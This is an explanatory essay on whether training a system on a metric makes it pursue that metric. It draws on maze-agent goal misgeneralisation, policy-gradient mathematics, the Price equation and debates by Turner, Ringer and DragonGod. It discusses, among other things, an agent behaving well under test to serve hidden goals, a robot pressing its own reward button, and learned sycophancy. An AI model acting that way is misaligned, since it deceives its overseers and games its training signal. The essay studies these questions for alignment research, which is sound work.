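# Whether selecting a learning system on a metric makes it pursue that metric

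## Selection, metrics and what it means to internalise one

A selection process scores variants of a system and keeps or strengthens the ones that score well. Natural selection is the oldest example, and the methods that train artificial neural networks are recent ones. These processes can produce systems that score extremely well. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have argued a good deal about the separate question of whether such a system also comes to aim at a high score, or only at things that went along with one.

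### Selection processes and their metrics

The *metric* is the quantity on which a selection process scores its variants. For natural selection, this is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. Organisms vary, and the traits of those that pass on more copies become more common.

*Gradient descent* trains nearly all neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired ones, so a lower loss is a better score. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in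 the direction of steepest increase and η scales the step.

*Reinforcement learning* does without desired outputs. An agent acts in some environment, a number called the reward comes back, and the algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become likelier in similar situations. The metric is usually the total reward the agent can expect over an episode. (When the agent is a neural network, gradient descent typically does the adjusting, so the two categories overlap.)

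Not everyone accepts that gradient descent belongs on this list. The LessWrong essay *Optimisation* groups it with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, but a reader objected in the comments that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another reader replied that one can picture all the possible small steps as competing, with the local slope of the loss determining which is taken. The objection is fair as a point about mechanism, which may well affect which high-scoring system a process arrives at. The difference in mechanism matters less for the basic question, because changes to the system depend on the score in all three cases.

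The process shapes a *policy*, a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. For example, a chess program maps positions to moves, and a language model maps the text so far to probabilities for what comes next. The *training distribution* is the range of situations in which the process scores the system, together with how often each occurs. A *proxy* is anything other than the metric that correlates with it in those situations, perfectly or imperfectly. Pain, for example, is a decent proxy for damage to an animal's reproductive prospects.

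### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Suppose a program generates a new maze for every episode and puts a simulated mouse in it. The metric is reward, which the mouse earns by reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes in the training distribution vary widely, but the cheese is always in the top-right corner. On this distribution, being in that corner is a perfect proxy for reaching the cheese because the two are *coextensive*, meaning that they occur in exactly the same cases.

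*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea of such a task to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in 2019. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by modifying a maze game from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games for testing how well agents generalise. Their agent learned to solve the mazes, but when they put the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal.

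Strictly, there are three candidate goals here: the corner, the cheese and reward. Reward is the metric, and the mouse receives it for reaching the cheese. A mouse that sought out cheese in any maze would please its designers without having internalised the metric in the strict sense. To find out whether it had, an experimenter would need to offer cheese without reward, or reward without cheese. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner uses this kind of choice to define a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably takes reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Langosco and colleagues treat reward and cheese together as the "intended objective". That does not undermine their experiment, but the difference matters a lot for systems that have some idea of how people score them. The maze agent has no such idea,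 since its only input is a picture of the maze.

### Behaving as if, representing, being moved

People who say that a system has internalised its metric may mean that it behaves as if it were pursuing the metric, that it represents the metric internally, or that it is motivated by the metric, so that its actions depend on what it expects will score well. One of these can be true without the others, and the maze illustrates this well.

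Langosco and colleagues define the behavioural sense formally by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the mouse follows. One treats the mouse as an agent with some reward function R, under which the path has probability p(τ | R), and averages this probability over the candidate reward functions, weighted by their prior plausibility. The other treats the mouse as a "device" that runs a fixed policy with no goal behind it. If the observed paths are more probable on average under the agent explanation, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. One can then infer which goal the mouse has from the posterior probability of each R, which is proportional to p(τ | R) times its prior.

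In the training mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" call for the same paths. Any given path is therefore equally likely under either goal, and the ratio of the two goals' probabilities stays at its prior value. An observer could watch a million training episodes and learn nothing about which goal the mouse has. The mouse behaves there as if it pursued reward, cheese and the corner all at once.

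In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. About halfway through the network they found 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, and 11 of these tracked the location of the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected the mouse's behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the network represents where the cheese is, even though heading for the corner would have brought the mouse close to the cheese in the training mazes.

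The network's representation of the cheese's position sometimes affects where the mouse goes. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value, the mouse often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is very direct evidence that the representation feeds into action. But the network also ignored the planted location in some mazes, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and steering it became harder the further the target lay from the route to the top-right corner. A network can therefore represent the cheese's position without pursuing the cheese, much as a biologist can define inclusive fitness precisely and feel no urge to maximise it.

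In the same study, the network went to the cheese about 71% of the time across roughly 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese by path and in a straight line) predicted which way it would go with 82% accuracy. Being close to the cheese seemed to make the network seek it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, which is a reason not to assume that a trained system must pursue either the metric or a single proxy.

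A cue can also divert a system that represents its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate small grids to a goal square. From the model's internal activity, they could decode a coarse map that included its position and the goal's. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off an optimal path were towards the key.

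Of the three senses, only being moved by the metric deserves the word *internalise*. A high score in training guarantees only the right behaviour in training, and a system may represent the metric as just another fact about the world, without being moved by it.

### Why it takes a new situation

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the standard test, reward devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a previously rewarding outcome unrewarding, for instance by moving the water in a rat's maze. It counts as evidence of a goal if the rat stops running to the old place with minimal further training, whereas the running was habit if the rat keeps going there.

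By that standard, the mouse that runs to an empty corner seems to act out of habit, and one might ask whether it has a goal at all. But a fixed series of turns can't fully explain its behaviour, because every maze is new and the mouse has to find a new route to the same corner each time.

This distinction matters because an agent can be capable and still pursue the wrong goal. Three agents might be placed in a maze with cheese in the bottom left corner. The first seeks cheese and collects it. The second never learned to navigate, so it bumps into walls and makes little progress. The third seeks a different corner and reaches it efficiently. In a video game the last two failures are equally harmless, but Langosco and colleagues argue that in general the capable failure may be more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad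 states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

Behaviour in new situations may not reveal a system's goal either. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail a behavioural test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with other goals may behave well under test when that serves them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove bounds on what an agent's past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour in unfamiliar environments, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Moving the cheese can distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that seeks the corner, but it would take another maze to distinguish either from an agent that seeks, say, "the nearest yellow thing".

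A more basic objection is that goals may not be inner properties of a system at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural methods depend on contestable definitions of "goal" and "agent", while methods that look inside a network assume that its internal states contain goals in a form that probes can detect. It proposes studying goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges from a system's interaction with its environment. Much of this seems right, and the scattered, context-dependent goals in the maze network give it some support. But we can still ask the question about metrics without assuming inner goals, by asking what the mouse will do when the cheese moves and which changes to the maze or the network would make it do something else.

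### Where the question comes from

The usual starting point is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. The paper suggests that some trained networks might run their own search with their own objective, and that this "mesa-objective" need only agree with the training objective on the training distribution. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red might afterwards seek either doors or red things. Turner's 2022 essay went further and argued that reward should not, in general, be expected to become what a trained agent pursues. The pseudonymous LessWrong author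 DragonGod then extended Turner's point beyond reinforcement learning in a short note, claiming that it holds for any selection process and any metric, including evolution and fitness.

These claims rest on different definitions. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser as a system that searches through options against an explicitly represented objective. Turner's reward optimiser needs neither the search nor the explicit objective, as long as it chooses reward over the task when the two diverge. A network could therefore count as pursuing reward under Turner's definition without being an optimiser of any kind under Hubinger's.

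### Heuristics and the price of direct optimisation

DragonGod's note also makes a point about computation that is easy to confuse with the claim about goals. A system that had internalised its metric and chose every action by direct optimisation would list the available actions, estimate how much each would add to the metric in the long run, and take the best. This is hard in chess and hopeless in the real world, with its continuous quantities, hidden information and astronomically many possible futures. DragonGod even says, in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, that the laws of physics rule it out. A weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that direct optimisation requires far more computation than any actual system can do before it has to act.

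Selection processes avoid this difficulty because they never have to predict consequences. DragonGod gives the example of a child who stubs a toe. To maximise fitness directly, the child would have to work out how stubbed toes affect its chances of reproducing decades later. Evolution instead selected on the actual consequences, over many generations and whole populations, and left the child with pain and a tendency to avoid it. Machine learning has a similar asymmetry. Developers often use orders of magnitude more computation to train a model than to run it once, and a training run can take months, while the finished model must answer in seconds or less.

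Hubinger and colleagues put the trade-off into a small formula. Measure optimisation in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on producing a system that does x bits of its own optimisation whenever it runs, and the remainder on tuning the system's ready-made responses. If the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy, that remainder is spread over all of them, so each situation receives

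(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. When N is small, tuned responses do most of the work and search at run time is hardly worth its cost. As N grows the first term shrinks, and it pays to have a system that can think on the spot. They call this a toy model, and they add that x has a ceiling, because the running system has only so much computing power. DragonGod's point is in effect that in the real world this ceiling is low compared with what full optimisation would take.

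Like people, the system will probably use *heuristics*, learned rules of thumb that worked well in the past, most of the time and plan explicitly for particular problems, such as a chess move or a trip. A commenter on DragonGod's essay agreed that explicit thought is too slow for most decisions, but stressed that it is useful in unfamiliar situations and for revising the heuristics.

So the use of heuristics alone is poor evidence that a system has not internalised its metric. A system that pursued only its score would use them too, for the same reason that a chess player who only wants to win uses opening theory. Better evidence is whether the system drops a heuristic when it stops working. A mouse that has learned "go up and to the right" may be using the rule as an easy way to get cheese. If so, it should drop the rule once it can see that the cheese is somewhere else. The maze agent often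 failed to do this. Limited computation explains that failure less well than it would for a creature in the real world, since finding the shortest path through a small maze is an easy problem.

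## What a score does to a learning system

The maze mouse kept running to an empty corner even though it was quite capable of finding the cheese. Following a single reward through the algorithm to see what it changes helps explain how training can produce this behavior.

### One update, step by step

*Policy gradient* methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that developers now use on language models as well as on game-playing agents. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic version under the name REINFORCE. It needs a policy that acts with some randomness, so let π(a | s) be the probability that the system takes action a when it observes s. One round of training goes like this:

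1. The system acts for one episode. At each step it observes its situation and draws an action from its own probabilities.
2. Something outside the policy scores the episode with a single number, R.
3. For each step, the algorithm calculates ∇log π(a | s), the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make the action just taken more likely in that situation. It adds these up over the episode.
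4. It changes the parameters by η(R − b)∇log π, where η is the learning rate and b is a *baseline*, often a running average of past rewards.

The reward appears once in this formula, as a multiplier. The update makes the episode's behaviour more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b. Apart from its sign, the direction of the change comes entirely from ∇log π, which depends on what the system observed, what it did, and how its parameters produced that behaviour.

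Suppose two identical mice take the same path through the same maze to the top-right corner, where the cheese is. One earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the other earns 1 for reaching the corner. Both receive exactly the same parameter update, because the designer's reason for giving the reward doesn't affect the update.

Basic REINFORCE applies the same multiplier to every step in an episode, so it strengthens a pointless detour on the way to the cheese along with the useful turns. This mostly averages out over many episodes, because detours occur in failed episodes too.

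The baseline deals with a different problem, the effect of adding an arbitrary constant to every reward. Grosse and Ba, in *Lecture 20* of a University of Toronto course, imagine a learner that gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no baseline, correct answers become more likely and wrong ones have no effect. If the rewards are 11 and 10 instead, any answer the learner gives becomes more likely, and a correct one only slightly more so. With −9 and −10, any answer it gives becomes less likely. All three schemes rank the answers identically. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant without changing the average update, so in the long run a reward's effect depends on how it compares with the learner's other rewards.

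### A mouse with two cues

Now shrink the maze to a single choice between right and left. The mouse has two inputs. The first, x₁, signals the cheese, and is 1 if the cheese lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left. The second, x₂, signals the top-right corner in the same way. The mouse goes right with probability

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Both weights start at 0, so at first the mouse is equally likely to go left or right. The cheese is in the corner throughout training, so both cues are 1. Going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns nothing. The learning rate is 1 and there is no baseline.

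For a unit of this kind, Williams derives a simple rule. Each weight changes by ηR(y − p)x, where p is the probability of going right, y is 1 if the mouse went right and 0 if it went left, and x is the cue attached to that weight. Suppose the mouse happens to go right. Each weight then changes by

1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

The next time both cues point right, the mouse will go right with probability σ(1), or about 73%. A second rewarded step raises both weights to about 0.77 and the probability to 82%.

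After the first rewarded step, an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and leaves the corner on the right. The cheese cue now contributes −0.5 and the corner cue +0.5, so they cancel and the mouse goes right 50% of the time. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because the two cues always agree in training and both weights get the same increase. After a thousand rewarded steps, the mouse would go right almost every time in the training maze but would still go right only half the time when the cues disagreed. If one cue were stronger, its weight would grow faster, regardless of which cue the designer wanted the mouse to follow.

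### The average update and the Price equation

Any single update depends on luck, so consider the average over everything the system might do. The probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Changing the parameters can only move probability from some episodes to others, and this means that ∇log π averages to zero over the system's own behaviour:

E[∇log π] = Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0.

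The baseline multiplies something that averages to zero, so it drops out. And when one of two quantities has an average of zero, the average of their product is their covariance. The expected change is therefore

E[Δθ] = η E[(R − b)∇log π] = η Cov(R, ∇log π).

So the average change in a parameter depends on how strongly reward is associated with behaviour that raising the parameter would make more likely. Williams proved that this average change also equals η times the gradient of expected reward. The algorithm therefore moves towards higher reward on average, without calculating that gradient directly.

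The mouse's first step is a numerical example of this. The mouse goes right half the time, with a reward of 1 and a slope of +0.5 for each weight, and left half the time, with a reward of 0 and a slope of −0.5. The covariance between reward and slope is therefore 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, each weight would rise by 0.25 whichever way the mouse went, so the average change would be the same but would no longer vary by chance.

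Evolutionary biology has a strikingly similar formula. Let x be any measurable trait of an organism and w its fitness, counted in offspring, with bars for population averages. The *Price equation*, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in the average trait from one generation to the next:

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) / w̄ + E(w Δx) / w̄.

The first term is the effect of selection. The second is the *transmission* term, which covers differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation. In *The Nature of Selection*, published two decades after his death, Price (1995) argued that one general model fits every kind of selection, including trial-and-error learning. He also explained that x need not influence what gets selected. If gold and silver occur together in a mineral, a prospector who picks samples by the colour of the gold will also end up with more silver.

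*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to language models. The population is made up of prompt-answer pairs, and a pair's fitness is the factor by which an update multiplies its probability. The transmission term is zero for any trait visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The term can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an update may change the activations that accompany the same answer.

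In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, was trained on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The prompt mentioned an answer that "another person" had suggested. Every version of the training rewarded only correct answers, but the versions differed in how often agreeing with the suggestion was also correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of test questions. When the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent from training, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess.

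These models settled on a proxy that scored much worse than doing the sums would have, because following suggestions that are right half the time earns only about half the available reward. Adding up the covariances over training reproduced the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033. Because the Price equation is an identity, this agreement confirms only that the covariances can be estimated well from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes between checkpoints and say it can't forecast the rest of a training run.

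A policy gradient has no population to choose among, and gets its variation from the randomness of one system's behaviour. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, connects the two formulas mathematically. As a population concentrates around its average, the regression slope of fitness on a trait becomes an ordinary gradient, so an update to a single set of parameters is a limiting case. In that limit, the population's spread of traits no longer determines how far each parameter moves, and the learning algorithm has to supply that scaling in some other way.

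Selection and policy-gradient learning also differ in their arithmetic. Price's formula divides by average fitness, so multiplying everyone's number of offspring by ten changes nothing, whereas multiplying every reward by ten makes the basic policy-gradient step ten times as large. Adding a positive constant to everyone's fitness weakens selection, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update.

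Natural selection and policy gradients also affect rare variants differently. If we ignore chance, a gene variant whose carriers leave twice the average number of offspring doubles its share of the population each generation, however rare it is. A policy gradient strengthens an action in proportion to how often the system takes it, so a rare action's share of the system's behavior grows far more slowly at first.

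A policy gradient update changes parameters, and each one may affect behaviour in many situations at once. The two-cue mouse learned its weights when the cues agreed, and those same weights determine what it does when the cues conflict.

### Turner's argument: reward as a chisel

Turner starts from this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent. His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste sets off reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Reward does not automatically create the thought "this pizza will be so rewarding", but it would strengthen that thought in a person who was already thinking it, and that person might gradually come to care about reward itself.

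Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has strengthened computations for recognising trash, picking it up and putting it away, not for getting the button pressed.

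Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. This is an obvious objection, but the theorems don't apply to real agents, because a real agent cannot try everything and would soon destroy itself if it did. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If people learned this way, Turner points out, the huge reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would eventually force everyone to travel there and take it.

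The two-cue mouse supports the main point. Its rewards made it go right in response to cheese and corners, and nothing in it came to represent reward. But the example also shows why the argument needs careful wording. The original essay claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022 as not true in general. Before the mouse's first reward, both weights were zero, so neither cue affected its decision to go right, but the update made its later decisions depend on both. A gradient can build a new connection to any input that was active at the time, even one the system was not already using.

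This weakens one of Turner's replies. Asked why an agent wouldn't think early on that putting trash away leads to reward, he answers that it might just as well think that putting trash away turns the wall blue, and asks why anyone would consider either idea. But if the mouse had a third input that was 1 whenever the wall was blue, and the wall was blue in training, that input's weight would also rise to 0.5. The weight on an input meaning "going right will be rewarded" would rise as much as the weight on the cheese cue. So the argument depends on the agent having no such input, or at least no easy way to compute one. That assumption is safe for the maze agent, though Turner has since qualified it for language models. In 2023 he also limited the essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment.

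### Ringer's account: reward as selection

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a forum post from the end of 2022, retells much of Turner's argument with a different emphasis. Ringer objects to the common analogy between reinforcement learning and a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits, since a model never receives anything like a biscuit and acts in each episode with no memory of earlier ones. Ringer suggests that a closer analogy is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed the ones that do and kill the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

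Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a platform game in which Langosco's group saw the maze result again. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and it still ran right when they moved the coin. This is unsurprising if reward selects among policies, because "go to the coin" and "go right" both scored well in training. It seems strange if one imagines that the agent wanted the coin in training and then changed its mind.

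The breeding analogy has its own weaknesses. A breeder needs to know nothing about dogs' brains, but a policy gradient calculates how each parameter contributed to the behaviour and adjusts it accordingly. Each version of the network also has to be a small step from the last, so a policy that would score very well may never appear if every route to it passes through policies that score badly. Turner's chisel analogy captures this dependence on the existing network better, while Ringer's breeding analogy makes it easier to see why a proxy can do as well as the intended goal.

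The mechanism doesn't support Ringer's further conclusion that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward" because the model doesn't see the reward. People can care about things they never perceive directly, such as their reputation after death, so a system could in principle pursue a score it never observes as long as it has some idea of it. Many policy gradient methods also train a predictor of upcoming reward as the baseline, and if that predictor shares parameters with the policy, the network already contains information about expected reward. Ringer does leave room for something close to reward-seeking, arguing that training would favour a model whose internal goal is highly correlated with the reward.

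### Only what the system already does

Whether a score works as a chisel or as selection, it can only act on behaviour that occurs. Williams assumes that the learner's own randomness provides the search, so an action the system never takes contributes no update of its own. The computation behind an action can be new, as the mouse's use of its cues was, but the action has to occur first. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this limit with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. A trait that correlated with high-quality actions became more common even though it was not part of the reward, while a trait that none of the available actions showed could not become more or less common.

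A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability. In practice, though, an answer with a probability of one in a billion will not come up in training, so training can't reward it directly. It may still become more likely if it resembles answers that do come up and score well, because similar answers depend on many of the same parameters.

How often a behaviour occurs matters as well as whether it occurs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, released in April, study what happens when the reward used in training differs from the true reward that the designers have in mind. In the simplest version of their model, each answer y has its own adjustable score, and answers with higher scores are more probable. During training that score rises at the rate

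π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the answer's reward and V is the average reward under the current policy. The answer's advantage over the average gets multiplied by its current probability.

Suppose the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all other answers −1, and the model currently gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's advantage over the average is 1.62 and the mediocre answer's is 1.42. But each answer's score rises in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, which is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's score rises about 17 times as fast. As the mediocre answer becomes dominant, the average reward climbs towards 0.8, and the best answer's advantage shrinks to about 0.2 while its probability falls further. Shang and colleagues prove that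 the resulting delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough.

The mediocre answer is worth 0.8, so scoring it at −1 would be a mistake. But the mistake helps here, because probability then moves straight to the best answer. The effect of a scoring error depends on the policy at the time. If the model rarely gave the mediocre answer, the same error would make almost no difference. A middling score for a bad answer does real damage when the model gives that answer often, even if the best answer still scores higher.

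These proofs cover a simplified learner with a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could leave it following only the easier one, while giving a point only for both could teach it both. When the two were about equally likely at the start, either scheme tended to work. In some cases half points worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so initial probability isn't the only thing that matters. The theory helped only modestly in choosing among 13 reward models, which are networks trained to imitate human judgements of quality. An accuracy measure that ignored the errors the theory classed as harmless was usually better than the standard measure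 at predicting which reward model would most improve a language model, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

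## Why selection cannot tell a metric from what always accompanies it

The designer's reason for giving a reward does not affect how the reward changes the mouse. *DragonGod's Shortform* makes a much more general claim, meant to cover evolution and every other selection process.

DragonGod thinks that learning systems in the real world generally don't end up pursuing the metric that shaped them because "selection just doesn't work that way", and doubts that the resources needed for direct optimisation are the reason. DragonGod argues that selecting for a metric selects equally strongly for all of its necessary and sufficient conditions, which DragonGod calls the *invariants of selection*, so the scores don't distinguish the metric from these other conditions. DragonGod concludes that the metric is underspecified and that the selected system can't internalise it.

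DragonGod offers this as an intuition. Part of it has a short proof, part of it needs rewording, and the conclusion is stronger than the argument supports.

### Two reward functions, one network

In any reinforcement learning run, we can fix all the random numbers in advance, including those that generate the mazes and determine the mouse's actions. The mouse begins with parameters θ₀. In round t, a mouse with parameters θₜ produces an episode τₜ, which the reward function R gives a score R(τₜ). The algorithm then calculates θₜ₊₁ from the old parameters, the episode, the score and anything it has stored from earlier rounds, such as a baseline.

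Now take a second reward function R′, which may be defined completely differently from R. Suppose that R′(τ) = R(τ) for every episode τ in the first run. Then a second run that uses R′ and the same random numbers ends with exactly the same network.

The proof is by induction on the rounds. Both runs start with θ₀ and nothing stored. Suppose they are in the same state at the start of round t. The same parameters and the same random numbers produce the same episode τₜ. The two reward functions agree on this episode because the first run visited it, so the algorithm receives the same score in both runs. It therefore makes the same update and stores the same things, and both runs enter round t + 1 in the same state. By induction, the final networks are identical.

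Nothing here depends on the details of policy gradients. The proof covers any method in which the reward function influences training only through the scores of visited episodes. A breeding programme that keeps the top tenth of a population qualifies, and so does an algorithm that stores old episodes and learns from them again later. (If the algorithm uses a separate reward for each step of an episode, the two functions have to agree step by step and not just in total.)

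Some methods use more of a reward function than its values on the episodes that took place. A planner might use it to score imagined episodes. Another algorithm might calculate how the reward would change if the mouse's behaviour changed slightly, and two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. To get the same training from two functions, these methods also need them to match on the imagined episodes or in their slopes. Supervised learning uses slopes too, but a version of the result still holds. If two rules for labelling pictures give the same label to every picture in the training set, they produce the same loss for every setting of the parameters, so the slopes match as well.

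In the maze experiment by Langosco's group, suppose one reward function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and another gives 1 for reaching the top-right corner. The cheese was in that corner in every training maze, so the two functions agree on every possible training episode, however well or badly the mouse performs. With the same random seed, training on either function therefore produces the same mouse. A researcher who trained a thousand mice on each would expect the same range of outcomes from both. The choice between the two functions therefore can't affect whether the mice learn to pursue the cheese or the corner.

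### Failures count as visits

The proof requires the reward functions to agree on every *visited* episode, including the failures, so the requirement is much stricter than it might seem from the finished system alone.

Suppose that the mazes also contain a pit, and that an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, falls into the pit or runs out of time. Expert mice never fall in, so whenever they finish before time runs out, they have also reached the cheese. But a beginner might get the cheese in 20% of episodes, fall into the pit in 30% and run out of time in 50%. It would then receive a reward for cheese in 20% of episodes, but a reward for finishing early in 50%. The two rewards differ on every fall, so they soon start to produce mice that behave differently. A mouse rewarded for finishing early may well learn to jump into the nearest pit.

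The correlation between finishing early and getting the cheese is only 0.5 for the beginner but 1 for the expert. Early training can therefore separate a metric from conditions that match it only among good policies. The conditions common to all of a trained system's successes will include many that training had already separated from the metric through the system's earlier failures.

This helps less once the mouse is skilled. It no longer falls, so further training can't reinforce the lesson that finishing early isn't enough. If the network changed in a way that weakened the lesson but didn't affect its behaviour in ordinary mazes, its scores would stay the same.

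The policy also affects whether an unusual situation distinguishes two reward functions. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. A mouse that gets lost there and reaches neither place earns nothing under either reward, so the two functions still agree. The maze distinguishes them only if the mouse reaches the cheese or the corner but not both.

### Which conditions tie

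A necessary condition for a high score is one that every high-scoring episode meets, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees such a score. DragonGod's phrase "necessary and sufficient conditions" could mean conditions of either kind or only those that are both. The word "equally" is accurate only if the phrase means conditions that are both.

Suppose 100 mice are in a maze with cheese in the top-right corner. Forty reach the cheese and score 1, and the rest score 0. Ninety leave the start square, which is necessary for reaching the cheese but not sufficient. Ten reach the cheese by a northern route. Taking that route all the way is sufficient but not necessary, because the other 30 mice that reached the cheese went another way. If a breeder keeps only the 40 successful mice, these conditions change as follows.

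| Condition | Before selection | Among the survivors | Covariance with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the start square | 90% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Taking the northern route to the cheese | 10% | 25% | 0.06 |
| Reaching the top-right corner | 40% | 100% | 0.24 |

Let r be the fraction of mice that succeed. A necessary condition that a fraction n of the mice meet has a covariance of r(1 − n) with reward, and a sufficient condition that a fraction s of them meet has a covariance of s(1 − r). A condition that is both has a covariance of r(1 − r), the most that any yes-or-no condition can have. Only conditions met by exactly the mice that succeed reach this maximum. More mice meet a merely necessary condition than succeed, and fewer meet a merely sufficient one, so n is greater than r, s is less than r, and both covariances are smaller than r(1 − r).

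A reward for cheese therefore selects less strongly for leaving the start square than for reaching the cheese, by a factor of six in this example. Weak selection can still make leaving universal, since every survivor has left the start square. A sufficient condition, such as taking the northern route, is not guaranteed to become universal. As more mice succeed by any route, 1 − r approaches zero, and the northern route loses its advantage over the others.

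DragonGod's argument is best read as about conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. On that reading, "equally" is right about the scores, but it doesn't follow that a system learns to rely equally on each of the tied conditions. The mouse with two cues puts more weight on the stronger cue, even when both predict the cheese perfectly.

DragonGod accepts this and adds that a system may internalise a proxy that only partly correlates with the metric if that proxy is easier to learn. The language models that learned to follow unreliable suggestions did something like this. A tie in score can't explain such cases, because a system pursuing a partial proxy scores worse than one pursuing the metric would. The explanation has to come from the learning process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others.

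### What a tie leaves open

A metric and the conditions that always accompany it produce the same scores, so a high score does not guarantee that a system has internalised the metric. DragonGod concludes that internalisation can't happen, which is a stronger claim. The tie doesn't support it, because the metric is one of the tied candidates and the scores give no more reason to expect a system to pursue a proxy than to pursue the metric.

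Suppose two students get full marks in an exam, and the examiner knows that one understood the material and the other memorised last year's answers. The examiner can't tell from the marks which student understood the material, but wouldn't conclude that neither did.

The same reasoning would rule out every proxy. The corner tied with the cheese throughout training, so by DragonGod's argument the mouse couldn't have internalised the corner. But it did learn to head for the corner, even in mazes where this earned no reward. The network acquired one tendency more strongly than another despite the tied scores. Something else about the training determined which tendency was stronger, and in another case it could favour the metric.

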